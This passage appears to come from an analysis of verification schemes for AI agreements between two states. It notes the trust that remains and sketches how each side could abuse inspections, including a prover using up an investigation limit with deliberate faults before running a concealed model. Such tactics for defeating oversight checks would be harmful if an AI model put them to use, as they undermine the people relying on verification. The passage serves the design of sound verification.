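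Even good tests would leave the two states relying on people. Friedman's list of what they must still trust includes inspectors, standards of evidence, the bodies that settle disputes, and each side's willingness not to use inspections for spying. A verifier could raise doubtful alarms just to see more of the prover's work. Limiting the number of investigations would discourage this, but a prover planning to run *M* could first use up the limit by deliberately causing faults.
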